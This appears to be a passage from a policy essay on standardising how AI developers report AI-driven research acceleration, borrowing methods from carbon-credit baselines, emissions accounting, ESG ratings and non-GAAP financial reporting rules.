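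For AI research, the alternatives would include hiring more staff or buying more computing for experiments. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on agents would presumably have spent some of it on people if agents did not exist, so its pace without AI would be higher than that of its present staff working alone. That pace also depends on whether the developer loses its agents or never had them. If it lost them tomorrow, it would have code that agents wrote and staff who had lost practice, whereas if it had never had them, it would have organised its work differently. Redwood Research defines uplift by a trade in which staff lose all AI assistance, but does not specify how the company would adapt.

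Additionality works somewhat differently for research. Work that would have happened anyway still counts, because AI gets it done in less time. Extra work, which people would not have done without AI, is easy to overvalue. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Suppose that in a month agents run experiments that would have taken people 400 hours, but people would have considered only 100 hours' worth of them good enough to run. If the rest are a quarter as valuable per hour, the agents' work is worth 175 hours (100 + 300 ÷ 4), not 400.

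### What studies of carbon credits found

Researchers have tested many of these imagined baselines against better comparisons. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, examined 26 projects in six countries that sold credits for preventing deforestation. For each project they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected areas that had resembled the project's land and lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. They used later forest loss in this mix to estimate how much forest the project's land would have lost without the project.

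Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and those that had saved much less forest than they claimed. Developers of 18 projects with enough data expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million of these, or 6%, corresponded to real reductions. The projects' baselines mostly assumed that past deforestation trends would continue, and overstated how much forest the areas would have lost without the projects.

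The replacement baselines are also disputed. Edward Mitchard and colleagues argued in a rebuttal that West's team had used unsuitable forest data and poorly matched comparison areas, and had made calculation errors that biased the results against the projects. Neither side could settle the dispute by measurement, because both were estimating how much forest would have been lost without the projects.

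The pattern extends beyond forests. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 carbon crediting projects and 51 studies of similar activities that had not earned credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then. Less than 16% of the projects' credits represented real reductions.

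| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No significant reduction |

West also co-wrote this review, so the two studies are not fully independent. Still, the shortfall appears across very different activities, even though projects had gone through outside checks before they received credits. A standard discount would not correct it, because even the two kinds of project that destroy industrial gases differ by a factor of four.

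AI developers would have similar freedom in choosing a baseline. A forest project earns more credits if its owner assumes high deforestation without the project. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold benefits from assuming fast progress without AI. In the earlier example, an expected pace of 14 points a year gave a speedup of 1.5. If the developer assumed that hiring alone would have raised that pace to 17, the speedup would be 1.2, and no outsider could prove the assumption wrong. If it wanted publicity, it could assume a pace of 10 and announce a speedup of 2.1.

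### Looking for a comparison without AI

West and colleagues at least had unprotected forests to compare with, but every frontier developer uses AI, so none can serve as a synthetic control. METR's estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers does not help much, because Anthropic's rivals also use agents. Subtracting their acceleration from Anthropic's would remove much of the effect to be measured.

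nostalgebraist's comparison with OpenAI in 2024 is the nearest substitute. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled at a time when, as he notes, agents were not good enough to explain it. If the same training method could double one company's pace without agents, then Anthropic's later doubling is weaker evidence that agents caused it. The argument relies on sparse public scores, and it does not rule out that AI is what keeps Anthropic's pace high now. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, and its guess of 80% refers to the present acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

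An experiment could in principle supply the missing comparison. In early 2025, METR ran one in which experienced open-source programmers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more programmers refused to take part in the second experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so the results understate the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Time measurements became unreliable too, because some participants ran several agents at once. Becker and colleagues think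 AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider their data a poor guide to the size of the effect.

A developer could avoid refusals by ordering its own staff to take part. For example, it could randomly select projects to go without agents for two weeks. This would measure the uplift on those projects fairly well, though staff may postpone the work that agents do best until the agents return. It would not show how the whole company would have developed without AI. The more agents contribute, the more the experiment would slow the company's work, so developers will be least willing to run it when the answer matters most.

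### Dividing a speedup among its causes

Even if everyone agreed on AI's share, they would still need a rule for turning it into a speedup. Suppose a developer's progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration. If shares add up, AI's part is

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8.

If they multiply, it is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

The remaining causes contribute a factor of 1.2 under the first rule, where shares add, and about 1.15 under the second, where they multiply. Multiplying 1.74 by 1.15 gives the total of 2, but multiplying 1.8 by 1.2 gives 2.16. The gap between the rules widens as progress speeds up. For a fivefold speedup, the same 80% share corresponds to a factor of 4.2 under the first rule and about 3.6 under the second.

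AI's share of an increase can depend on the order in which one adds the causes. In the earlier example, the developer's pace rose from 10 to 21 points a year. If AI alone would have raised it to 15, and extra staff and computing alone would have raised it to 14, then adding AI first attributes 5 of the 11 extra points to AI, or 45%. Adding AI last attributes the step from 14 to 21 to AI, which is 7 points, or 64%. Both calculations are correct, so two developers could each choose the one that suited them.

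Multiplication avoids the ambiguity in this case. AI multiplies the pace by 1.5 and the other causes multiply it by 1.4, which gives 2.1 in either order. The 1.5 is also the ratio of the actual pace to the pace expected without AI. Multiplying also fits how Cotra combines labour and computing. Causes can interact, since agents may make extra computing more valuable by running more experiments on it. But a standard needs a rule, and this one gives parts that recombine into the total.

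It would also need a rule for AI's indirect effects. Tadepalli's low estimate of AI's share counts computing for experiments separately, even if the developer bought more of it because of AI. Suppose that such purchases account for a factor of 1.2 within the 1.4 in the example. AI's part is then 1.5 excluding them and 1.8 (1.5 × 1.2) including them. The project standard for carbon includes side effects like these, but reporting them on a separate line seems better here, because no record will show why the developer bought its computers.

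Anthropic's policy avoids these calculations by using a loose test. Once progress has doubled, the test requires only that AI, as opposed to headcount, computing power or general productivity, is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Both METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure of less than half could pass. This makes sense for a warning, but it does not produce a number that readers can compare across companies.

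### Which figure to standardise first

Progress speedup can be standardized much sooner than the part due to AI. Both numbers in the ratio come from models that exist, an outsider with access can repeat the calculation, and developers can restate old figures when the method improves. The disagreements are mostly about conventions, and even a poor convention is useful if everyone follows it. A common formula for the part due to AI would make developers' reports look alike, but each company would still supply its own imagined pace without AI, as carbon projects did with their baselines.

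Policy arguably needs the figure that uses a case without AI as its baseline. A company that doubles its pace by hiring can't keep doing so for long, whereas one that doubles it with AI may speed up further as its models improve. Governments would want to respond differently to the two. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may have to match regulatory thresholds to the pace of automation, and a progress speedup does not measure automation.

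This is a good reason to keep estimating AI's part, but it does not make the estimates more comparable. Progress speedup is also useful to policymakers by itself. Chan and colleagues worry that institutions may adapt more slowly than AI advances, and a regulator with half as much time to prepare for the next model has that problem whether the developer sped up by hiring people or by deploying agents.

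Developers could publish the two figures separately, as companies do with avoided emissions and their emissions inventories. A developer might report a standard speedup of 2.1 and, below it, an estimate that AI caused 45% to 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of AI and other causes multiply, that means a speedup of 1.4 to 1.8 from AI alone. The developer would also describe its assumed case without AI, including how many people it would have hired and how much computing power it would have bought.

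Safety obligations could then depend on the standard figure, with AI presumed to be the main cause unless the developer showed otherwise. The obligations would sometimes apply to a company that had merely grown quickly. But such a company could produce its hiring and computing records much more easily than a regulator could prove from outside how fast the company would have moved without AI.

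## Combining activity data into one figure and grading its reliability

A developer estimating how much AI speeds up its researchers has to combine records of coding, experiments and planning into one number. Companies that report emissions do something similar when they convert records of fuel and electricity use into tonnes of greenhouse gas.

### How companies calculate emissions

The calculation multiplies three things:

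emissions = activity data × emission factor × global warming potential

Activity data are quantities such as tons of coal burned. An emission factor is the amount of a gas that each unit of activity releases. The global warming potential converts that gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over 100 years.

Companies take the last two from shared tables, such as the US EPA's *GHG Emission Factors Hub* (2025). A short ton (907 kg) of anthracite, a hard coal, releases 2,602 kg of carbon dioxide, 276 g of methane and 40 g of nitrous oxide. For a company that burns 100 short tons, the sum looks like this:

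| Gas | Released | Warming potential | Carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 260,200 kg | 1 | 260,200 kg |
| Methane | 27.6 kg | 28 | 773 kg |
| Nitrous oxide | 4.0 kg | 265 | 1,060 kg |
| **Total** | | | **262,033 kg** |

The company only had to weigh its coal. Two companies that burn the same amount and use the same table will report the same emissions.

Britain has not changed its conversion factors for fuels such as propane and fuel oil since 2021, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *2026 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* (2026), but it updates the factor for electricity every year because the mix of power stations changes. The electricity factor fell by 26% in 2026. In a companion document with the same title, Bert, Bahou and Robertson (2026) attribute 19 percentage points of that fall to changes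 in the grid, covering two years because the department had switched to more recent data. The other six or seven points came from corrections and changes of method. A company that used as much electricity as before would therefore report a 26% fall in emissions from electricity, about a quarter of which did not come from cleaner power.

Shared tables also spread mistakes. Until 2026 the British table gave the refrigerant R-511A a factor of 6.9 kg per kilogram, calculated using the wrong ingredient. The correct figure was zero. Every company that relied on that factor made the same error, so their figures were wrong but still comparable. Someone also has to maintain the tables. Sidley's *U.S. EPA Eliminates Key Scope 3 Role* reports that in July 2025 the EPA abolished the unit behind its model for estimating emissions from spending, shortly before many companies would need the model to comply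 with a Californian disclosure law.

### A factor table for AI research

Nobody seems to have published a factor table for AI research. Each row of such a table would probably be a type of task, perhaps from Epoch AI's list, and the factor would be the number of human hours that one agent hour replaces. If the factor for debugging were 2, then 500 agent hours of debugging would replace 1,000 human hours. The table would also need a counterpart to the warming potential, to express the value of an hour of debugging relative to an hour of experiment design. Physics provides at least a starting point for comparing methane with carbon dioxide, but nothing similar exists for comparing research tasks.

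The larger problem is that the factors would vary. A ton of anthracite contains about the same carbon whoever burns it, whereas the hours that an agent replaces depend on the model, the task and the team. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts code output per person at Anthropic at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, when staff probably had a much stronger model, and 8 times in the quarter after that. A factor from late 2025 would have been less than half the right size three months later. Factors would also differ between teams. Someone who supervises ten agents at once probably catches fewer of their mistakes than someone who supervises one, so each agent hour replaces less human work.

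A standard could instead fix the method and let developers calculate their own factors every quarter. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a method that might work. It measures a person's working time by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message to an agent, counting each window once even if several agents were running. An AI model then reads a summary of the session and estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. If the person was active for two hours and the estimate is six hours, the factor is 3 engineer-hours per hour of human attention.

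All developers would have to use the same judging model with the same instructions. When that model is retired, they would need to run its successor on a stored set of old transcripts. Otherwise, the effect of switching models would look like a change in productivity.

### The combining rule

Even if the speedup factor for each activity is exact, the total depends on how one combines them. For example, suppose a researcher used to spend 40% of a 40-hour week coding, 30% waiting for experiments and 30% thinking. AI makes the coding 5 times as fast and the thinking 1.2 times as fast, but doesn't shorten the waiting.

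| Activity | Hours before AI | Speedup | Hours for the same work with AI | Work done in the old hours, in pre-AI hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 80 |
| Waiting for experiments | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Thinking | 12 | 1.2 | 10 | 14.4 |
| **Total** | **40** | | **25.2** | **106.4** |

The researcher finishes the same work in 25.2 hours, which is 1.59 times as fast. But if we average the three speedups, weighted by time, we get

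0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 2.66.

This is also the last column divided by 40. It would be the right answer if the researcher kept the old timetable, wrote five times as much code and had a good use for all of it. That seems unlikely when the number of experiments has not changed. The average would also become infinite if coding were instantaneous, even though the same week's work would still take 22 hours, a speedup of 1.82.

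"Weighted by time" is also ambiguous. With AI, coding takes up only 13% of the shorter week, waiting 48% and thinking 40%. Averaging the speedups with these later shares as weights gives 1.59 again. A standard that asked for a time-weighted average without specifying the period would therefore allow both figures. Researchers could easily collect the later shares by accident. METR (2026), for example, asked people in a survey how they divide their working time among activities, and someone who has used agents for a year may no longer remember the old division.

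Real researchers do something in between. When coding gets cheap they do more of it, up to a point. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one activity can stand in for another. Kwa uses a formula for two activities, and it extends naturally to three or more:

U = [Σ s × g^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the labour uplift, s is each activity's share of time before AI, g is its speedup, and the sum runs over all activities. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time in the most productive way. If no activity can replace any other, σ is 0 and the uplift is 1.59. At σ = 1 the formula becomes a product, 5^0.4 × 1^0.3 × 1.2^0.3, which gives an uplift of 2.01. At σ = 2 the uplift is 2.66. Three developers with identical researchers could therefore report 1.6, 2.0 and 2.7 because they assumed different values of σ, even if their arithmetic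 was correct.

The same-work rule, which gives 1.59, seems the best choice for a standard. It needs no estimate of σ, and it matches the ordinary meaning of getting a job done faster. But it understates the gain for people who have moved their effort to the tasks AI does best, and there is some evidence that many have.

### From eight times the code to a researcher's uplift

That evidence comes from Kwa's estimate of what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output implies for its researchers. Kwa assumes that the researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with code, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. At σ = 1, the uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83.

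One might expect this to depend heavily on σ, as in the three-activity example, but it hardly does:

| σ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move most of their coding time elsewhere, so eight times the code implies a very large speedup per hour. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speedup can explain the same output. The two effects almost cancel out when output has risen to about 7.4 (e²) times its earlier level, which is close to 8.

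The calculation also rules out σ = 0. Researchers who had spent half their time coding and kept all their activities in fixed proportion could at most double their code output, however fast coding became. The same-work rule is therefore a poor description of what Anthropic's staff do, though it can still serve as a deliberately cautious convention.

This is a reason for a standard to collect output as well as speedups, because output already reflects how people have rearranged their time. Kwa's result also depends on the share of time spent coding and on how much AI speeds up the rest of the work. The half-and-half split is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. If coding had taken up 30% of the time, the uplift would be 8^0.3, or 1.87. With the half-and-half split, if AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

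The code may also be worth less per line. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and when Kwa models that separately, the uplift drops to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI-written code also tends to be verbose. In METR's trial in early 2025, ten programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent rise, since AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times the baseline.

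The extra code also includes code that people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of a project's dependencies, and code that they write because it has become fun. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, and probably above 2. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Most of the dispute is about how much the extra code is worth, which Anthropic could help settle with data it already has.

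### Two figures for the same electricity

Sometimes there are good arguments for two different factors, as with purchased electricity in emissions accounting. Since 2015, the rules have required companies to publish two totals wherever customers can choose their source of power by contract.

The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted for, for example by buying certificates from a wind farm. For power without such a contract, it uses the emission factor of the residual mix, which is the power left on the grid after other customers have claimed their share.

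Suppose a company uses 10,000 megawatt-hours in a year on a grid that emits 200 kg per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 2,000 tonnes. If it holds wind certificates for 8,000 megawatt-hours and the residual mix emits 300 kg per megawatt-hour, its market-based emissions are 600 tonnes.

Each figure misses something. The location-based figure would not change even if the company signed a long-term contract that got a new wind farm built. The market-based figure would be 3,000 tonnes without the certificates. Buying them cuts it by 80%, even if they come from a wind farm that has been running for years and no power station runs any differently as a result. If companies could publish only one figure, most would presumably choose the lower.

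The value of agents' work is similarly ambiguous. The $600 a day that OpenAI reports for its median researcher is based on the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI did not report what the agents cost it to run. If that cost were $200 a day, a rival with the same usage that reported at cost would appear to use a third as much. And if OpenAI halved its prices, its figure would drop to $300 even if nobody's work changed.

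Outsiders can check list prices, which also roughly indicate what the developer gives up when computers are scarce, because it could have sold the same capacity to customers. But unreleased models, which developers use for much of the work, have no list price. The developer's cost is a better guide to the resources the agents consume, but it depends on private contracts. A standard should call for both figures, with the list price held at its base-year level and unreleased models priced like the most similar released one. Developers that want to keep their costs secret could publish the yearly percentage change in cost instead.

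The same solution would work for the combining rule. A developer could publish 2.66 if it also published 1.59 and a reconciliation between the two.

### Grading the evidence

Two figures that follow the same rule can still differ in how much guesswork went into them. Financial reporting deals with this through the fair value hierarchy in IFRS 13, the international standard for estimating what an asset would sell for. It has three levels:

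- **Level 1:** quoted prices for identical assets in an active market, such as the price of a listed share.
- **Level 2:** other inputs that outsiders can observe, such as the price of a similar bond.
- **Level 3:** inputs that nobody outside can observe, such as the company's own forecast of a start-up's income.

An estimate takes the lowest level of any input that significantly affects it. If a company values a start-up using observable interest rates and its own income forecast, the whole valuation is Level 3. Companies show the totals for each level separately and must disclose far more for Level 3, including the main assumptions and how changing them would affect the value.

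Emissions rules are moving in the same direction. For value-chain emissions, companies currently have to describe their data and state what percentage of emissions they calculated with data from suppliers and other partners. The GHG Protocol's draft revision would require them to report the tonnes separately by type of data. In one version, the top tier covers emissions measured directly or calculated from data specific to the activity and site. The second tier covers other estimates based on physical units, and the third covers estimates based only on money spent. The fourth is for emissions that a company is "unable or unwilling" to classify. The working group also considered numerical quality scores but preferred tiers, which 80% of members supported.

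Something similar could work for AI research acceleration:

| Grade | How the figure came about | Example | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Counted | Directly from logs or records | OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays | The counting rules |
| B. Calculated | From counted data and stated assumptions | Kwa's uplift of 2.83 | The assumptions, and results under alternatives |
| C. Judged | From people's own estimates | The median uplift of 4 in Anthropic's staff survey of March 2026 | The exact question, who answered and how many |

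The rule that a combined figure takes the grade of its lowest-graded input should also apply to AI research acceleration. An uplift of 1.59 based on accurate timesheets would still be grade C if the speedups of 5 and 1.2 used to calculate it came from researchers' survey answers. METR's progress speedup of 1.9 would be grade B because it depends on both recorded test scores and assumptions about how hard the tests are.

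People's own estimates should get the lowest reliability grade because they can be badly wrong. In METR's early trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that, and Anthropic's staff have much more practice. Vague questions make such estimates even less reliable. METR's later survey asks about speed and value separately, because someone can become ten times as fast at a task that was hardly worth doing.

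A figure with a high grade is not necessarily useful. The GHG Protocol warns that the type of data is not by itself an indicator of quality, and this applies even more to AI. Agent-workdays get an A although they show little about how much faster research is going, and an honest answer to a good survey question may be more informative. Developers should therefore publish the grades next to the figures, but not use them to choose which figures to publish. There should also be no unclassified tier. The emissions draft has one because companies have thousands of suppliers, but an AI developer knows where its own numbers come from.

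### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Without common rules, organisations can give the same company very different sustainability ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. Across 924 companies, the correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

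Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how much weight each agency gave to every category, and used the results to split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies measure the same category differently | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies cover different categories | 38% |
| Weight | Agencies give categories different importance | 6% |

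The shares are averages over all pairs of agencies. For two ratings from the same owner, scope accounted for 81% of the difference. With an alternative statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement overall. Weight had only a minor effect throughout. Agencies disagreed even on plain facts, such as whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, where the correlation was only 0.59.

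If AI reporting follows this pattern, agreeing on what counts as research would remove a good part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. Developers would also have to agree on how to count an agent hour or a successful task.

The 6% is a less reliable guide to how much the combining rule would matter for AI developers. A simple weighted sum explained 79% to 99% of the variation in each agency's ratings, so the agencies were using much the same kind of formula with different weights. AI developers might use different kinds of formula, and the three-activity example shows how much that matters when AI speeds up one activity far more than the rest.

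The study also found that agencies that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Surveys of researchers could have the same flaw. An AI enthusiast may say that AI makes every activity much faster, so asking about ten activities would not give ten independent pieces of evidence.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because this would "set in stone an imperfect measure", invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The objection applies to any fixed formula for labour uplift, but it is much weaker if developers also publish the time shares and speedups for each activity, and their grades. Anyone with a better formula could then apply it to the same data, including data from earlier years.

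## Presenting the figures and reconciling the headline number

A developer whose researchers have an uplift of 1.59 under the same-work rule may prefer to announce 2.66, the time-weighted average. A standard need not forbid this. Listed companies have long published their own versions of profit, and regulators mostly let them if they also show the official figure and how the two differ.

### American rules on companies' own measures

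In the United States, companies' official figures follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). A non-GAAP measure adds or leaves out items relative to the closest GAAP figure. If we ignore tax, a company that earned $50 million after paying $20 million to close a factory might announce an adjusted profit of $70 million.

Such measures spread in the late 1990s, and some were misleading. In 1999, Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts announced a profit that left out a one-off charge of $81.4 million but included a one-off gain of $17.2 million, without mentioning the gain. *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) reports that the shares fell by roughly 10%, adjusted for the market, on the day the SEC took action in January 2002. Later that year, Congress told the SEC to write rules for such measures.

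Under the SEC's *Regulation G* (2003), a listed company that publicly discloses material information containing a non-GAAP measure must also present the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation showing the amounts that separate the two. Cooley's *Non-GAAP Financial Metrics and Disclosures* (2025) notes that companies must reconcile EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to net income, although operating income would look closer. An AI standard should likewise name the figure to which developers must reconcile their results. Otherwise, a developer could reconcile 2.66 only to a flattering intermediate figure.

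A second rule, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, requires companies to give the GAAP figure equal or greater prominence in SEC filings and earnings releases. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff interpretations, gives examples of what breaks this rule:

- putting the company's own figure first, or in larger type
- calling it "record performance" without describing the GAAP figure just as prominently
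- charting only the company's own figure
- starting the reconciliation with the company's own figure

AI developers often announce their figures in blog posts, so a prominence rule for developers should cover every public use of a figure. A post with 2.66 in its title would need the standard figure in the title too.

Some measures mislead even with a reconciliation, and the SEC's staff warn that a measure can be so misleading that even detailed disclosure would not fix it. They object to measures that leave out normal, recurring cash costs of running the business, or that remove one-off losses but keep one-off gains. A ratio that counted a model's practice during training as agent labour would probably deserve the same objection, because few readers would guess that most of the hours were part of the experiment.

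An industry can also define its own alternative measure. American property companies report "funds from operations", which their trade association defined, and the SEC's staff accept that definition. A company may publish its own variant if it follows the other rules. AI developers could agree on a definition of agent-workdays and report the figure beside the standard uplift.

Regulation G would not cover an uplift or a progress speedup, because neither is a financial measure. They are closer to the subscriber numbers and hotel occupancy rates in Deloitte's *Certain Financial or Operating Metrics*. In 2020 the SEC told companies to consider disclosing such metrics if they use them to manage the business. But these metrics often have no official counterpart, so companies have nothing to reconcile them to. AI research needs a common figure before anyone can reconcile a headline number to it.

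### Management's measures under IFRS 18

The international rules will go further under IFRS 18, which will bring some of these measures into the financial statements for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. RSM UK's *IFRS 18 understanding management defined performance measures* points out that the auditor will then have to cover them.

The standard calls them management-defined performance measures. Its definition, which Australia's standard-setter, the AASB, reproduces in its own version, covers subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications outside its financial statements to convey management's view of an aspect of the whole company's performance. The definition excludes subtotals that the standards already require or list as exempt. Companies must presume that any other subtotal they use publicly conveys management's view, unless they have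 reasonable evidence that it does not.

In a single note, the company lists all these measures and warns that other companies' measures with similar names may not be comparable. It explains why each measure is useful, how it is calculated, and how it reconciles to the closest official subtotal. A sample in the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024) starts from an operating profit of 57,000. It adds back 6,100 of impairment losses and 3,800 of restructuring costs, then subtracts 1,800 of gains on selling property and equipment, which gives an adjusted profit of 65,100.

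If the company changes, adds or drops a measure, it must explain the reasons and effects, and restate the earlier figures unless that is impracticable. A rule like this would be especially useful for AI. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong results on research tests voluntarily, but warn that they could leave out weak ones. Under the rule, a developer that had publicised a task success rate of 46% would have to explain why if it dropped the measure after the rate fell to 40%.

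IFRS 18 is narrower in scope than Regulation G. Disclosure Hub's *Management-defined performance measures* (2026) explains that the IASB considered including cash flow measures but decided against it. An AI standard should cover any number that a developer presents as evidence of faster research.

A dispute about the new standard is directly relevant to speedups measured against a case without AI. Suppose an airline made a profit of $10 million in a year of war. It adds $15 million for extra fuel costs and $35 million for tickets it thinks it would otherwise have sold, and announces a profit "excluding the war" of $60 million. The fuel costs appear in its accounts, but the $35 million never will, because those tickets were not sold.

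The IFRS Interpretations Committee tentatively concluded in *IFRIC Update June 2026* (2026) that a management-defined measure may include such hypothetical income. IFRS 18 does not restrict how companies calculate these subtotals. A measure only has to represent management's view faithfully, so it can comply without being a good measure.

Disclosure Hub's *More on management-defined performance measures* (2026) reports that many respondents accepted the technical reasoning but disliked its conclusion. The UK's Financial Reporting Council expects companies not to present what their results would have been if a major event had not happened. Patrick Matos, a Brazilian professor and standard-setter, thought it "highly unlikely" that managers could estimate such results properly. Deloitte questioned how a measure based on something that never happened could faithfully represent anything.

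The same objections apply to a developer's estimate of its pace without AI. A standard that allows such estimates alongside the common figure should at least require a label such as "management's estimate".

### Whether the rules reduced misleading use

Kolev and colleagues tested the American rules on 104,954 quarterly results from 1998 to 2004. If companies exclude only one-off costs, those exclusions should not predict later expenses. Before the SEC intervened, each dollar excluded was associated with 55 cents of expenses over the next four quarters. After it intervened, the figure was 24 cents. Twenty-eight companies stopped publishing their own earnings measures. Their exclusions had been worse than average, so the rules seem to have discouraged some of the worst offenders.

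But the quality of "special items", which investors usually regard as one-off, got worse after the rules, and Kolev and colleagues suspect that managers moved recurring costs into that category. They compared periods before and after a wave of accounting scandals and reforms, so they cannot attribute the whole improvement to the reconciliation. They also took earnings figures from an analysts' database rather than from companies' own announcements.

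Any early gains did not last. Ashby, Christensen and colleagues found in *A Decade Later* (2026) that the link between exclusions and future performance was more than twice as strong in the most recent decade as in 2003–2012. The link weakened after the SEC sent companies a series of critical letters in 2016, but then returned almost to its earlier level. In the recent period, managers left recurring items out of 88.6% of their adjusted earnings figures. More than a third of the results that Ashby and colleagues examined by hand had exclusions too unusual to fit a common category.

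The adjusted figures are still informative because they point to the more lasting part of profit. Ashby and colleagues found that adjusted earnings were 4.4 to 9.4 times as persistent as the items companies excluded from them. Investors seem to respond to the adjusted and official figures in combination, as Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do we really know what we think we know about investors' reliance*. Because the law requires companies to publish both, nobody can observe how investors would react to the adjusted figure alone.

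This evidence supports reconciliation for AI figures, but it also suggests that developers should not decide for themselves which adjustments to use. A standard could list a few kinds, such as a different activity definition, boundary, baseline or combining rule, and require a full explanation of any other. Someone would also have to keep checking compliance, since the effect of the 2016 letters faded within a few years. The prominence rule matters more for AI because readers of news stories about it are less likely than investors to look up a reconciliation.

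### What sustainability standards add

Sustainability standards have to define each metric more carefully than accounting rules do, because accounting rules can rely on a company's books to define most of the inputs. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American non-profit, published standards for 77 industries in 2018. The IASB's sister board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), took them over in 2022.

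Each industry's SASB standard lists the topics most likely to matter to investors and the metrics for each topic. Every metric has a technical protocol, which sets out the units, what to include and how to calculate it. Software companies, for example, report their energy use in gigajoules. The protocol covers both the energy they buy and the energy they generate, and explains how to calculate the energy content of fuels. The standards also list "activity metrics", such as data storage capacity, which help readers compare companies of different sizes.

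A protocol for agent-workdays would have to settle similar details. Suppose an agent starts an experiment, waits 20 hours for it to finish and spends 4 hours on the code and results. It has worked three eight-hour workdays if waiting counts, and half a workday if it doesn't. Two developers could therefore both say they "divide running time by eight" and report figures that differ sixfold.

The ISSB's general standard, IFRS S1, requires a company that develops its own metric to explain how it defines and calculates the metric, the inputs and significant assumptions it uses, the method's limitations, and whether a third party has validated the metric. If a figure is highly uncertain, the company must say so and identify the source of the uncertainty. The climate standard, IFRS S2, also requires companies to explain why they chose their method for measuring emissions and what they have changed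 since the previous year.

Under IFRS S1, companies normally revise the previous year's estimates when they learn something new about that year, whereas under IAS 8 they leave them unchanged. The IFRS S1 approach suits AI research better, because a developer may discover only months later that much of its agents' code had to be rewritten.

### Materiality

None of these disclosures is compulsory in every case. Under the ISSB's rules, a company can leave out information that is not material, even if the standard describes it as a minimum requirement. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors, lenders and other creditors. The rules set no fixed percentage for materiality, so the company has to judge what matters. Amazon made a similar judgement when it told the SEC that its R&D total did not matter.

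This test would be too weak for AI because it covers only what investors need to know. The difference between an uplift of 1.3 and 1.5 may hardly affect a developer's share price, but it could matter to a government deciding how soon to prepare for the next model. European sustainability standards use a broader test called double materiality, which also covers a company's effects on people and the environment. That would bring in more of the relevant information, but the developer would still decide what is material.

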